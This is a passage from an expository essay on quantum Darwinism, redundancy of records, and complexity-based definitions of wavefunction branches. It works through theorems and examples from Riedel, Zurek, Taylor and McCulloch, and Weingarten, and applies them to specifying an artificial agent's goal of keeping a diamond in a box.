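| Photons in the fragment | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.71 | 2.00 |

The long plateau near 1 bit is a sign of redundancy that physicists look for. An observer learns nearly everything about the atom's position from the first few photons, and the next several dozen only confirm it.

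Redundancy is the number of separate fragments that each supply the fact. Requiring a perfect copy would be too strict, so the definition allows a small deficit $\delta$. If $f_\delta$ is the smallest fraction of the surroundings that supplies all but a share $\delta$ of the information, the redundancy is $R_\delta=1/f_\delta$. In the table, ten photons supply more than 90 percent of the bit and nine do not, so $R_{0.1}=10$. Ten observers with ten photons each could all work out where the atom is, each with about 97 percent accuracy if they used the best possible measurement.

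### A microsecond of sunlight

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated the redundancy for a small sphere in a superposition of two positions, lit from one direction by a hot body such as the sun. Once the light has shone for much longer than the decoherence time $\tau_D$,

$$R_\delta\approx\frac{t/\tau_D}{\ln\!\big[1/(2\delta\ln2)\big]}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$ this amounts to one new record about every two decoherence times. Requiring each record to contain 99 percent of the information instead of 90 percent reduces the number of records by only a little more than half. Because decoherence times are so short, the records quickly become very numerous. After one microsecond in sunlight, a grain of dust one micrometer across has left about 100 million records of its location in the scattered photons.

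Light that arrives equally from all sides, though, decoheres the sphere just as effectively but produces no redundant copies. The record consists of changes in the photons' directions, and directions that are already completely random cannot store anything new. Riedel and Zurek (2011), in *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, worked out the cases in between and found that a source covering more of the sky is less able to make records. They also point out that air molecules can decohere an object without leaving usable records, because collisions between the molecules scramble the information.

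The dust figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because the derivation assumes a sphere much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and a micrometer-sized grain is not that small. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, also objects that the photons in this calculation carry the record in phase differences too small for any human eye to detect. This matters less for the diamond, because a thief moves it by many thousands of wavelengths. Riedel and Zurek note that a single photon able to resolve the two positions becomes fully correlated with the object. Strasberg agrees that ordinary optics reveals the positions of objects wider than about a hair in a form that people can easily see.

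### What the general theorems guarantee

Sunlight is one environment among many. An agent needs to know whether two incompatible facts could both leave many copies, because it would then have two rival descriptions of the world to choose from. Ollivier and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the copies are perfect and numerous enough. Let the environment consist of $N$ parts, and let the system's observables $B$ and $C$ have redundancies $R(B)$ and $R(C)$. If

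$$R(B)\times R(C)>N,$$

then $B$ and $C$ commute on every state the system may be in, so both can have definite values together.

The proof starts from the $R(B)$ separate copies of $B$, at least one of which must fit into $N/R(B)$ parts or fewer. There are more than $N/R(B)$ separate copies of $C$, so at least one of them shares no parts with that copy of $B$. One observer could then read $B$ from the first fragment while another reads $C$ from the second, which is possible only if $B$ and $C$ are compatible. For 10,000 photons, 101 copies of each fact are enough to guarantee this. A companion theorem shows that all facts observers read from the same set of fragments are coarse-grainings of one most detailed observable, which is the pointer observable if the records last.

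Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, dropped the assumption that there are good copies. They proved that, for any quantum evolution of a finite system into an environment with many parts, nearly all the parts can contain information about only one measurement of the system, the same one for each part, up to an error that shrinks as the number of parts grows. Xiao-Liang Qi and Daniel Ranard strengthened this result in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels* (2021). In the earlier theorem the number of exceptional parts could grow with the environment, whereas Qi and Ranard confine them to a region whose size does not depend on the size of the whole.

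Two limitations make these results less useful for the diamond. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse as the number of possible states of the system increases, so for a stone of $10^{22}$ atoms we have to apply the theorem to a few chosen variables. The theorems also rule out copies of incompatible facts but don't guarantee that the environment contains any information about the system.

More specific models give evidence that copies do form. In *Amplification, Decoherence, and the Acquisition of Information by Spin Environments*, Zwolak, Riedel and Zurek (2016) studied a two-state system surrounded by many spins. When the interaction only decoheres the system, redundant records form unless every spin starts out completely random or pointing along the one axis where the interaction leaves it unchanged.

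Strasberg doubts that this is typical of nature, since very few systems outside the laboratory interact with their surroundings in such an orderly way. Perfect redundancy about a system's *present* state places many constraints on the forces involved, and heating or cooling tends to destroy it. Strasberg therefore counts records of the past. In one example, an optical cavity coupled to a thousand oscillators starts in a superposition of two opposite field states. The oscillators soon record which state it is in. Later the field drains away and the mutual information between the cavity and its surroundings drops toward zero, but small fragments of the surroundings still identify which state the cavity began in. Dinosaur bones are similar, since they are evidence that dinosaurs once existed without being evidence that any exist now.

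This version also helps with the problem of too many consistent sets of histories. Strasberg proves that past events with redundant records approximately obey the ordinary rules of probability, which is what the consistency condition was meant to ensure. Events can obey those rules without having redundant records, so requiring such records removes many of the consistent sets that Dowker and Kent found.

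### Laboratory tests

Everyday decoherence is too fast and thorough for anyone to watch copies accumulate, so experimenters build small systems whose surroundings they control. The review *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) describes tests with a nitrogen-vacancy center (a defect in a diamond crystal) and an emulation on an IBM quantum computer with five qubits (two-state quantum systems).

Zhu, Salice and colleagues used two circuits in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (2025). In the larger, which had twelve qubits, two represented the system and ten represented the photons around it. Random gates copied the system's state into the ten environment qubits with varying quality. As the number of environment qubits grew, the system's states, grouped by the measurement results from those qubits, clustered around the two pointer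 states.

The smaller circuit had nine qubits: one system qubit, four that recorded it, and four more that could disturb the records. With the disturbance off and the copying at full strength, the measured mutual information between the system and a single recording qubit was close to 1 bit. It stayed near 1 bit as the team added more recording qubits, then rose to about 1.83 bits when they included all four (the ideal value is 2). The plateau near 1 bit persisted under small disturbances.

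These results closely match the calculation for the copy state. They confirm what follows once copying happens, but because the team programmed the copying gates, they don't show how often copying happens outside the laboratory. The evidence for that still comes from calculations such as the one for sunlight.

### Records on regions of space

All these results start with a system already picked out, such as an atom, a dust grain or a qubit. An agent with a new model of physics may have no list of such systems. *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* (Riedel, 2017) assumes much less, namely that the world consists of many small sites in space and that we know which sites belong to which region. It does not require choosing a system, environment, apparatus or observer.

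Suppose that an observable $A$ of one region $F$ has possible outcomes $i$, each with its own projection operator $\Pi^F_{A:i}$. A second, separate region $F'$ contains a record of the same observable if, for every $i$,

$$\Pi^{F}_{A:i}|\psi\rangle=\Pi^{F'}_{A:i}|\psi\rangle.$$

Selecting an outcome in either region leaves exactly the same piece of the wavefunction, which Riedel calls a branch. The redundancy of $A$ is the number of separate regions with such a record. In the copy state, the atom and each photon count equally as records of "left or right".

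Several recorded observables are compatible if a single division of the wavefunction into branches gives each of them a definite value in every branch. Riedel's condition for compatibility depends only on where the records are. Observable $A$ "pair-covers" $B$ if some two records of $A$, taken together, overlap every record of $B$. The theorem is that if no observable in the set pair-covers another, all of them are compatible and define one joint set of branches.

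The proof needs only two moves. By the definition of a record, one may swap any record of an observable for another when its operator acts directly on $|\psi\rangle$. Operators on separate regions also commute. Let $F$ be any record of $A$ and $G$ any record of $B$. Since $B$ does not pair-cover $A$, some record $F'$ of $A$ avoids $G$. Since $A$ does not pair-cover $B$, some record $\hat G$ of $B$ avoids both $F$ and $F'$. Then, leaving out the outcome labels,

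$$\Pi_A^{F}\Pi_B^{G}|\psi\rangle=\Pi_A^{F}\Pi_B^{\hat G}|\psi\rangle=\Pi_B^{\hat G}\Pi_A^{F}|\psi\rangle=\Pi_B^{\hat G}\Pi_A^{F'}|\psi\rangle=\Pi_A^{F'}\Pi_B^{\hat G}|\psi\rangle.$$

We can swap $\hat G$ back to $G$ and use the separation of $F'$ and $G$ to turn the last expression into $\Pi_B^{G}\Pi_A^{F'}|\psi\rangle$, which equals $\Pi_B^{G}\Pi_A^{F}|\psi\rangle$. The order in which the two projectors act on $|\psi\rangle$ therefore makes no difference. Riedel extends the argument by induction to any number of observables.

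### Two sets of facts in one state

Redundancy alone, however large, would not be enough. Riedel's counterexample is a state that Peter Shor devised to protect quantum information from errors. Arrange nine qubits in three rows of three and prepare

$$|\psi\rangle=a|\xi_+\rangle+b|\xi_-\rangle,\qquad|\xi_\pm\rangle=\Big(\frac{|000\rangle\pm|111\rangle}{\sqrt2}\Big)^{\otimes3},$$

where each of the three factors describes one row. Anyone who holds a complete row can measure whether its sign is plus or minus. All three rows give the same answer, so the state contains three records of the sign. Anyone who holds a complete column can instead count the 1s and note whether the number is even or odd. All three columns agree about that, so there are three records of the parity as well.

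The two facts are nevertheless incompatible. If $a=b$, every column is certain to show an even number of 1s. But once someone reads the sign of one row, the columns show an even number only half the time. A larger grid of $M$ rows and $M'$ columns gives $M$ records of the sign and $M'$ of the parity, with no upper limit on either. People who read rows would agree perfectly among themselves, and so would people who read columns, but no single set of branches makes both groups' facts definite. The product of the two redundancies equals the number of qubits, which is the point where the condition of Ollivier and colleagues stops applying.

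The theorem does not apply here because every row crosses every column, so each observable pair-covers the other. Such records are also very fragile. Reading the sign of a row, like reading the phase in the copy state, requires access to every qubit involved, and one stray photon could destroy the record. Records of a diamond's position in scattered light are more robust, since most of them remain when some are lost.

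To exclude such cases in general, Riedel has to introduce a length. For any pattern of recording regions, there is a state in which all the records of one observable lie inside a single record of another, whose regions form the same pattern on a larger scale. A rule based only on the shapes of the regions can't distinguish the two observables. Riedel therefore fixes a distance $\ell$ and admits only observables with at least three records, each in a region no more than $\ell$ across and more than $\ell$ away from the others. A region of that size can touch at most one of another observable's records, so any two such regions leave at least one of those records untouched. No admitted observable can then pair-cover another, and all admitted observables share one set of branches.

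Two records would be too few to single out one description. The vector for the atom and photon allowed two equally good descriptions, each with two records, and adding a second photon left only one.

Riedel does not derive $\ell$ from a more basic principle. One suggestion, which he calls poetic, is to set it at about 20 centimeters, the size of a human brain. The branches would then reflect whatever several brains could record. The theorem also assumes perfect records, and Riedel has not shown that the branches remain stable when records contain small errors. It is unclear how the construction would look to a moving observer under relativity.

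The reliance on space is just as important. *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations* (Nelson and Riedel, 2017) applies the idea to a model of the early universe that starts from a uniform vacuum. In the model, gravity causes short waves in many separate places to record the same long waves, so the long waves qualify as classical facts without anyone choosing them as the system. But dividing the same wavefunction by wavelength instead of position can yield incompatible "pseudorecords". Nelson and Riedel dismiss these because the parts that contain them overlap in space, so separate observers could never read them separately. An agent whose new model had no notion of place could not make that argument.

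### Why copies may not be enough

Strasberg maintains that redundancy is necessary but not sufficient for objectivity. A record may change too quickly to read, or consist of something that no available instrument can detect. The mutual information between the system and a fragment can also include quantum correlations that no measurement on the fragment reveals. Physicists have responded with stricter definitions. One, spectrum broadcast structure, requires that the system and the fragments have only classical correlations and that each fragment be enough to identify the system's state without error. Strasberg's own definition uses only the classical information that particular measurements would yield. Neither definition guarantees that people can make the measurements needed to read the records.

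*The meaning of redundancy and consensus in quantum objectivity* (Chisholm, Innocenti and Palma, 2023) distinguishes redundancy, the number of times the environment contains the information, from consensus, the largest number of observers able to extract it. The two can differ greatly when the information is spread over several places. Suppose each pair of photons reveals where the stone is only through whether their polarizations match. An observer who catches one photon from each pair learns nothing about where the stone is, however many pairs there are.

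Agreement between records can also mislead. In one of Strasberg's examples, every qubit in the environment is a very reliable indicator of a past event, but in a small share of cases all of them are wrong together. Reading a second qubit gives no information beyond the first, so the records agree perfectly but aren't redundant by Strasberg's definition. A hundred screens connected to one camera are copies of this kind. The theorems help against a thief with access to the camera only if the records are independent, and an agent can't establish independence by counting records.

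In the later programming challenge, Riedel asks that branches form a tree over time and that each contain only limited entanglement. The 2017 theorem applies to a single moment, so it doesn't connect the branches at noon to those at midnight. If heat scrambles one of an observable's three records in between, the observable no longer qualifies, and two branches merge. Riedel expects that above some threshold branches will divide without recombining, but has not proved it. With Strasberg's records of the past, a fact about noon can still count at midnight even if the object is gone, as long as enough of the records last.

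Entanglement is a harder problem. A state can consist of many particle pairs, each entangled in the same way as the atom and its photon, with one member of every pair here and the other a mile away. The total entanglement can be arbitrarily large. But each pair contains only two records of anything, so under the rule of three the whole state is a single branch, which contains all the entanglement. Dividing a state like this into branches would not reduce the computation needed to simulate it.

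### The stone, the screen and the sealed box

None of these physicists discusses goals for artificial agents, so applying their work to the diamond is an inference. Suppose two agents receive different light from an open box, and one has a classical model of the room while the other has a quantum model. If the light each receives contains independent, readable records of the diamond, the agents will agree on whether it is in the box, even though one model contains particles with definite positions and the other a wavefunction. They do not need a shared vocabulary for the diamond, but they must agree on which regions of space are separate, and each must be able to tell which feature of its light corresponds to "in" and which to "out".

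Like decoherence, redundant records don't single out the diamond, since the light contains just as many copies of facts about half of it. But under Riedel's conditions all these facts belong to one set of branches, and "the diamond is in the box" is a coarse-graining of that set. The agent no longer has to choose between rival ways of dividing up the wavefunction, though it still has to find the right coarse-graining among very many.

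The list also includes the forgery, "the screen shows a diamond." The light in the room carries as many copies of that fact as of the stone's presence, and Riedel's theorem treats the two facts alike. Because they are compatible, the agent can at least represent the case in which the screen shows a diamond and the box is empty. A goal can assign that case a value of 0, but the records don't determine whether it should.

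Redundant records are harder to find when the diamond is in a sealed, dark box. If the walls and contents have settled to one temperature, heat radiation reaches the stone about equally from all sides, much like the light that decohered Riedel and Zurek's sphere without leaving copies. Any air inside will tend to scramble the records it holds. Light that left before the lid closed contains many copies, but only of where the stone was then. Under Riedel's definition, however, any region of space can hold a record, including a region inside the stone. If the whole diamond is either here or in a thief's pocket, checking for carbon gives the same answer where its top, middle and bottom layers would be. With $\ell$ set at half a millimeter, a one-carat stone has room for three such records, which exist even while the box is closed.

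The same trick shows why counting records cannot measure how permanent a branch is. Experimenters have sent molecules of about 10,000 protons and neutrons along two paths at once and then observed interference between the paths. Riedel points out that every one of those particles was, in a sense, a record of the path, yet the experimenters could still bring the alternatives back together. This would not have been practical if the two configurations had been thoroughly scrambled. Riedel therefore suggests that circuit complexity, the smallest number of elementary operations needed to turn one branch into the other, might be a better measure of the distance between them.

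## Can branches be defined by computational difficulty?

To see interference between "the diamond is in the box" and "the diamond is outside it", a physicist would have to undo every difference between the two alternatives in the stone, the air and the light. Circuit complexity is the number of steps this would take.

A quantum computer applies gates, which are elementary operations on one or two qubits. The circuit complexity $\mathcal C(U)$ of a transformation $U$ is the smallest number of gates needed to carry it out. The same definition applies to any system that can be described as a collection of small parts. Flipping $N$ qubits takes about $N$ gates, but turning a simple state of $N$ qubits into a typical random one takes a number of gates that grows exponentially with $N$.

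Taylor and McCulloch, in *Wavefunction branching* (2023; published in *Quantum* in 2025), use these counts to define branches without choosing a system or an environment. They start by asking when someone could replace a superposition with a random choice among its components without any feasible experiment revealing the change.

### Hard to interfere, easy to tell apart

The definition uses two quantities for each pair of components $|a\rangle$ and $|b\rangle$. The distinguishability complexity $\mathcal C_D(a,b,\Delta)$ is the smallest number of gates in any circuit $U$ for which

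$$\big|\langle a|U|a\rangle-\langle b|U|b\rangle\big|\ge 2\Delta.$$

The interference complexity $\mathcal C_I(a,b,\Delta)$ is the smallest number of gates in any circuit $U$ for which

$$\big|\langle a|U|b\rangle\big|+\big|\langle b|U|a\rangle\big|\ge 2\Delta.$$

The number $\Delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how well the circuit has to work. A perfect circuit of the first kind leaves $|a\rangle$ alone and reverses the sign of $|b\rangle$, and a simple test can use that difference in sign to tell the two states apart. A perfect circuit of the second kind swaps the two states, which takes essentially as many gates as detecting their relative phase. Both quantities approximate the number of gates needed for the actual experiments, and Scott Aaronson, Yosi Atia and Leonard Susskind proved that they are accurate up to a constant factor and a few extra gates.

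A decomposition $|\Psi\rangle=\sum_i c_i|\psi_i\rangle$ into orthogonal components is then good if, for every pair $i\neq j$ and some small $\epsilon$,

$$\mathcal C_I(\psi_i,\psi_j,\epsilon)-\mathcal C_D(\psi_i,\psi_j,1-\epsilon)\gg 1.$$

The two tolerances make this condition demanding. It must take little computation to tell the components apart almost perfectly, and a lot to detect even faint interference between them. There is no fixed threshold for "much greater than 1", so being a branch is a matter of degree.

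A large interference complexity is enough to ensure that short experiments can barely distinguish the superposition from the coin toss. If two components have equal weights and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, replacing the superposition with the coin toss changes the probability of any result by at most half a percentage point in any experiment with fewer gates than the interference complexity (up to the constant factor). But a longer experiment may still be feasible if the phase is well protected while it runs. The other half of the condition rules this out, because anything that easily tells the components apart also easily disturbs their phase.

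In a plain-language summary, Taylor and McCulloch illustrate the idea with Schrödinger's cat. It is much harder to bring a dead cat back to life than to check whether a cat is alive, so "alive" and "dead" are good branches. By contrast, one gate can swap the left and right positions of the single atom in a container, and one gate can tell them apart, so these positions are not branches until something else becomes involved.

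### Worked examples

Let $N$ qubits be in the state $\alpha|00\cdots0\rangle+\beta|11\cdots1\rangle$. This is the copy state of the atom and its photons, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A single gate that reverses the sign of $|1\rangle$ on one qubit distinguishes the components, so $\mathcal C_D=1$. Swapping the components requires flipping every qubit. A circuit that misses one qubit produces no overlap, because that qubit still has the wrong value. So $\mathcal C_I$ is of order $N$, and the two components are good branches when $N$ is large.

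Even so, Taylor and McCulloch consider this a borderline case, because the gates that swap the components are all alike and very simple, and some measures of complexity give such gates little or no weight. This is consistent with the interference experiments with large molecules.

If we replace $|11\cdots1\rangle$ with a random state $|\eta\rangle$, swapping it with $|00\cdots0\rangle$ takes a number of gates exponential in $N$, but telling the two apart takes only a constant number. Measuring ten qubits gives ten zeros every time in $|00\cdots0\rangle$ and only about once in a thousand tries in $|\eta\rangle$. Scrambling therefore produces good branches in far smaller systems than copying does.

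Both components can also be scrambled, for example if two different random circuits, with $D_1$ and $D_2$ layers of gates, produced them from the same simple state. Swapping them means undoing the first circuit and then running the second, which takes about $(D_1+D_2)N$ gates. Distinguishing them means undoing the shorter circuit and checking whether the simple state comes back. With $N=100$ qubits and 50 layers in each circuit, swapping takes about 10,000 gates and distinguishing takes about 5,000. The ratio is only 2, but the difference is about 5,000, so the components count as good branches.

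The parity code generalizes Shor's nine-qubit state, in which two incompatible facts each had three records. It has $m_2$ rows of $m_1$ qubits. If the two components are "every row has sign plus" and "every row has sign minus", reading the sign involves all the qubits in one row, so $\mathcal C_D=m_1$. Changing all the signs takes one gate per row, so $\mathcal C_I=m_2$. With 1,000 rows of 3 qubits, the sign defines good branches. With 3 rows of 1,000 qubits, good branches are defined instead by whether each column has an even or odd number of 1s. If the grid is square, the encoded states have no good branches, however large the grid is.

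Riedel's redundancy theorem needed a fixed length to exclude such cases, whereas here the comparison of two gate counts is enough.

### The opposite of an error-correcting code

An error-correcting code stores quantum information in such a way that small disturbances cannot damage it. Suppose that a code can correct every error of complexity up to $c$, and let $|\psi_i\rangle$ and $|\psi_j\rangle$ be two of its codewords, the states that represent different messages. The standard condition for exact correction implies that, for any circuit $U$ built from two such errors,

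$$\langle\psi_i|U|\psi_i\rangle=\langle\psi_j|U|\psi_j\rangle,\qquad \langle\psi_i|U|\psi_j\rangle=0.$$

The first equation means that $U$ cannot help distinguish the codewords, and the second that it cannot help swap them. The complexities of distinguishing and swapping them must therefore both be at least $2c$. The smaller complexity limits how well the code protects against errors, so if all kinds of error are equally common, the most efficient codes have two large and roughly equal complexities, whereas branches need one to be far larger than the other.

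In the grid with 1,000 rows of 3 qubits, an experimenter has to apply a thousand gates to learn the phase between the components, while stray operations on the three qubits of a single row can reverse that phase. If each gate works correctly 99 percent of the time, the probability that all thousand work is about 0.00004. Without error correction, an attempt to measure the phase will almost certainly destroy it. Frequent correction can change this, so Taylor and McCulloch also define "adversarially robust" branches, whose interference complexity is exponential in their distinguishability complexity.

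### Why branches should last

A goal such as keeping the diamond in the box all night requires branches that persist. The argument that they do relies on the second law of quantum complexity, a conjecture by Adam Brown and Leonard Susskind. Under this conjecture, the complexity of a quantum state almost always increases until it is exponentially large in the size of the system. The complexity of $N$ qubits is analogous to the entropy of a classical system with $2^N$ degrees of freedom.

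Suppose that a circuit $U_0$ detects interference between two branches now, and that the system then evolves for a time $t$ under its Hamiltonian $H$. One way to detect the interference later is to run the evolution backward, apply $U_0$, and run the evolution forward again:

$$U_t=e^{-iHt}\,U_0\,e^{iHt}$$

(in units where $\hbar=1$). If $U_0$ is a single gate, most of this cancels at first because the gate has affected only its immediate neighborhood, so a much shorter circuit has the same effect. If $U_0$ is already a large circuit, almost nothing cancels, and the complexity grows at a steady rate that no longer depends on $U_0$. The same reasoning applies to the circuit that distinguishes the branches. The larger of the two complexities should therefore grow at least as fast as the smaller one, so the gap between them should not close.

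Taylor and McCulloch illustrate this with a simple model in which each complexity grows at a rate proportional to $\mathcal C/(\mathcal C+k)$. With $k=1$, a complexity of 1 grows at half the maximum rate and a complexity of 1,000 at 99.9 percent of it. The initial gap of 999 widens and levels off at about 1,006, while the ratio of the two complexities falls toward 1. This is why the definition uses a difference rather than a ratio.

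The argument is heuristic and conjectural. It assumes that no unexpected shortcut exists, which is plausible for random circuits but less certain for real materials. It also stops applying once the complexities become exponentially large. A related result doesn't need the second law. If a system began in a nearly unentangled state, returning it to that state is at least about as hard as detecting interference between its branches, because reversing the evolution also tests the phase. With the wrong phase, the system would not return to its starting state.

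In the simple model alone, the branches remain branches, but an agent would find them harder and harder to tell apart as the information spreads. Conserved quantities prevent this. Suppose that a simple operation $\mathcal U$ commutes with the Hamiltonian and multiplies the two branches by opposite signs. Evolving the state backward, applying $\mathcal U$, and evolving it forward again is then the same as applying $\mathcal U$ alone, so the same short circuit distinguishes the branches at any later time. This circuit can't help to interfere the branches, because it never turns one into the other, so the interference complexity can keep growing while the distinguishability complexity stays low.

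Taylor and McCulloch expect, for example, that a superposition of very different energies will form good branches, because an object's temperature is easy to measure long after other information about its past has become scrambled. They expect something similar for quantities that are only roughly conserved, such as local densities or (they hope) whether a cat is alive. Riedel's hydrodynamic variables, such as the number of carbon nuclei in the box, are of this kind, but nobody has yet derived them from the complexity criterion.

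### Weingarten's rival definition

Taylor and McCulloch give a test that many decompositions of the same state might pass. Weingarten (2021), in *Macroscopic Reality from Quantum Complexity*, instead proposes a quantity to minimize. For branches with weights $p_i=\langle\psi_i|\psi_i\rangle$, it is

$$Q=\sum_i p_i\,\mathcal C(\psi_i)^2-b\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Here $\mathcal C(\psi_i)$ is the least work needed to build the branch from a state whose particles are not entangled, using only operations on neighboring points of space. The first sum is the expected squared complexity of a branch. The second sum is the entropy of the weights, which grows as the state divides into more branches, and the constant $b$ sets how much the entropy contributes to $Q$. On this account, the right set of branches is the one with the smallest $Q$.

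A branch splits in two as soon as splitting would reduce squared complexity by more than the entropy penalty. For two equal halves, the penalty is $b\ln2$, or about $0.69b$. If a branch has a squared complexity of 100 and each half would have 20, the reduction is 80, so the branch splits only if $b$ is below about 115.

An earlier version, *Hidden Variable Quantum Mechanics from Branching from Quantum Complexity* (2018), used the mean complexity without squaring it. Squaring makes the complexities of distant, unentangled systems add up as their entropies do, so a laboratory in one city branches independently of one in another.

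Everyday objects can appear only if $b$ is neither very small nor very large. If it is very small, entropy adds almost nothing to the quantity being minimized, and the minimum consists of branches with hardly any entanglement. According to Weingarten, this would cut bound states into unrecognizable fragments. A diamond, whose atoms share entangled electrons, would presumably be cut up too. If $b$ is very large, splitting never lowers the quantity, and the whole universe is one branch.

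Weingarten proved upper and lower bounds on the complexity of a family of entangled states, and both grow as the square root of the volume over which each particle's wave function is spread. Squared complexity is therefore comparable to a volume, and so is the constant $b$. In a later version, *Vacuum Branching, Dark Energy, Dark Matter*, Weingarten (2023) estimates $b$ at around $10^{-18}$ cubic meters, the volume of a cube one micrometer on a side. This estimate depends on the hypothesis that empty space itself branches and that this branching accounts for dark energy and dark matter. A looser upper bound of about one cubic millimeter comes from the fact that people never experience their brains in a superposition of contradictory ideas.

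Ordinary experiments cannot determine $b$, because branching in Weingarten's theory does not affect how the quantum state evolves. A proton sent through two slits would produce the same interference fringes whether or not its wave function had branched on the way. Weingarten proposes to determine $b$ from experiments in which a human observer registers that branching has occurred. If that is the only evidence, an agent could not find $b$ with its own instruments. Designers who defined a goal over these branches would have to supply $b$ themselves, and a bad choice could leave the agent with no diamonds to look after.

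### How the two definitions compare

In the 2025 essay that set the programming challenge, Riedel judges Taylor and McCulloch's criterion to be better motivated physically, since it concerns what experiments could reveal. Its main defect is that the decomposition isn't even approximately unique. Weingarten's method returns a single exact answer once $b$ is fixed, which is what the challenge called for. (Strictly, Weingarten assumes without proof that the minimum is unique except for special states.)

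Riedel suspects that minimizing a quantity may force a precise answer where nature has none. In most models of decoherence, interference fades smoothly, whereas Weingarten's branches appear at the instant a threshold is crossed. Entanglement within a branch probably can't extend much beyond the length scale set by $b$. This would help explain why the everyday world shows so little entanglement, but it may conflict with experiments that maintain interference over long distances. Riedel also doubts that changing $b$ merely groups the same branches more or less finely.

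Taylor and McCulloch's definition avoids $b$ but has other gaps. It uses a fixed grid of sites, so applying it to continuous fields seems to require a preferred grid spacing. Riedel has some hope that the spacing would cancel when one complexity is subtracted from the other. The definition also depends on the error $\epsilon$, and little is known about how the branches change with $\epsilon$. It has no version compatible with relativity, while Weingarten has attempted one for his own definition.

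Neither definition gives Riedel the script he wanted. Finding the shortest circuit for a given task is generally infeasible, so a program could at best approximate either rule. Riedel also lists open questions, including whether the two definitions ever disagree dramatically and whether either kind of branch can merge again. Weingarten argues from the second law that mergers almost never happen, except in systems so isolated that no outside record of the merger would exist.

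### Two good decompositions of one state

The failure of uniqueness is easiest to see in an example that begins with a Bell pair, two maximally entangled qubits such as the atom and its first photon. Keep one qubit isolated and let the other interact with a large environment until a deep random circuit has scrambled it. The result is

$$|\Psi\rangle=\frac{|0\rangle|\eta_0\rangle+|1\rangle|\eta_1\rangle}{\sqrt2}=\frac{|+\rangle|\eta_+\rangle+|-\rangle|\eta_-\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

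where $|\eta_0\rangle$ and $|\eta_1\rangle$ are scrambled states of the environment and $|\eta_\pm\rangle=(|\eta_0\rangle\pm|\eta_1\rangle)/\sqrt2$.

In either form, one gate on the isolated qubit tells the two components apart, so $\mathcal C_D=1$. Interfering the components requires swapping $|\eta_0\rangle$ with $|\eta_1\rangle$ in the first form and $|\eta_+\rangle$ with $|\eta_-\rangle$ in the second. The obvious way to do either is to unscramble the whole environment, apply one gate and scramble it again, and there is usually no much shorter way. Both interference complexities are therefore huge, and both decompositions are good. But they are incompatible. The isolated qubit is definitely 0 or 1 in one and definitely $+$ or $-$ in the other, and no finer set of branches includes both facts.

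Readable records would leave only the first form as a good decomposition. If one more photon scattered off the isolated qubit and recorded whether it is 0 or 1, swapping the components of the second form would take only two gates, a sign change on the qubit and another on the photon. Scrambling alone doesn't distinguish the two forms, because it hides the environment's record of "0 or 1" as thoroughly as its record of "$+$ or $-$".

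This suggests requiring redundant records, as in quantum Darwinism. Taylor and McCulloch consider this requirement but don't adopt it. Before the extra photon arrives, the only readable record is the isolated qubit, so neither decomposition would count under a redundancy rule. The state would be a single branch that still contained all the entanglement between the qubit and its environment. A stricter rule gives fewer, more entangled branches. If branches are supposed to explain why the everyday world has so little entanglement, they have to form often enough to keep the entanglement within each branch low. Riedel's rule of three records had the same problem with a collection of distant pairs.

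Taylor and McCulloch add that a single qubit can make the difference. Unless the qubit is perfectly isolated and frozen, its contact with the rest of the world will ruin any attempt to measure the phase. That is a good reason to treat the state as a coin toss, but it doesn't determine which alternatives the toss is between. They leave open whether a weaker structure than a list of branches might be unique.

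Weingarten's rule only partly resolves the ambiguity of the Bell pair. Before any scrambling, both forms consist of two unentangled components with equal weights. Each form has zero complexity and an entropy term of $b\ln2$, so they tie exactly. Weingarten assumes that the minimum is unique except in such special states. But even a near tie would be a problem for an agent, because a tiny change in the state could switch the minimum from one set of facts to a quite different one.

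Some decompositions are compatible. Suppose that, whatever the relative phases of a state's three components $a$, $b$ and $c$, separating $a$ from the other two gives good branches, and so does separating $c$ from the other two. Taylor and McCulloch proved that all three components are then good branches. For example, if "in the box" separates well from "in the thief's pocket or on the table", and "on the table" separates well from the other two, then the three places form one consistent list.

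### Programs that look for branches

Exact complexities are out of reach, so recent work uses tests that need less computation. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Matrix Product States and Tree Tensor Networks* (Cedillo Vayson de Pradenne and Cotler, 2026) studies algorithms that receive many copies of an unknown quantum state and return a simple description of it. The descriptions are matrix product states, which represent a chain of particles compactly when distant parts of the chain are only slightly entangled. The main theorem guarantees a description nearly as good as the best one of a chosen size. If the accuracy and the size of the description are fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the length of the chain.

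They extend the method to superpositions of several such states. The algorithm returns the components and their amplitudes if no measurement on $k$ or fewer sites reveals much interference between them. This partly answers Riedel's challenge, because nobody has to specify which sites form an object. But the test omits half of Taylor and McCulloch's condition, that the components be easy to distinguish. The codewords of Shor's nine-qubit code would pass for $k=2$, because measurements on one or two qubits show no interference between them, but they aren't good branches.

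*Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system* (2026) follows branches through time. It labels each branch by a sequence of spin directions and calculates the overlap between two branches with different histories. In its approximation, the overlap is a product of one factor per time step, much like the product of photon overlaps for the atom. The overlap shrinks exponentially with the total separation between the histories, summed over time, so a brief large difference can separate branches as well as a long small one. The paper also tests this prediction numerically. The calculation supports the idea that branches form inside an isolated system, but it starts from spin directions that the physicists chose, so it is useful more as evidence about how branches separate than as a way to discover them.

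### The diamond without a list of objects

None of this work concerns goals, so applying it to the diamond is again an inference. "In the box" and "outside it" should pass Taylor and McCulloch's test by an enormous margin. Checking a small part of the box for carbon takes few operations, while swapping the two alternatives requires acting on about $10^{22}$ atoms. The stone's own atoms are enough to make the swap this hard, so the result also holds in a sealed, dark box.

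Swapping the two branches is harder than stealing the diamond. A thief can move the stone in a second, but a swap would also have to exchange everything else that differs between the branches, including the light that has left the room and the thief's memory of the theft. Gate counts are only a rough guide to what people can do, as Taylor and McCulloch acknowledge.

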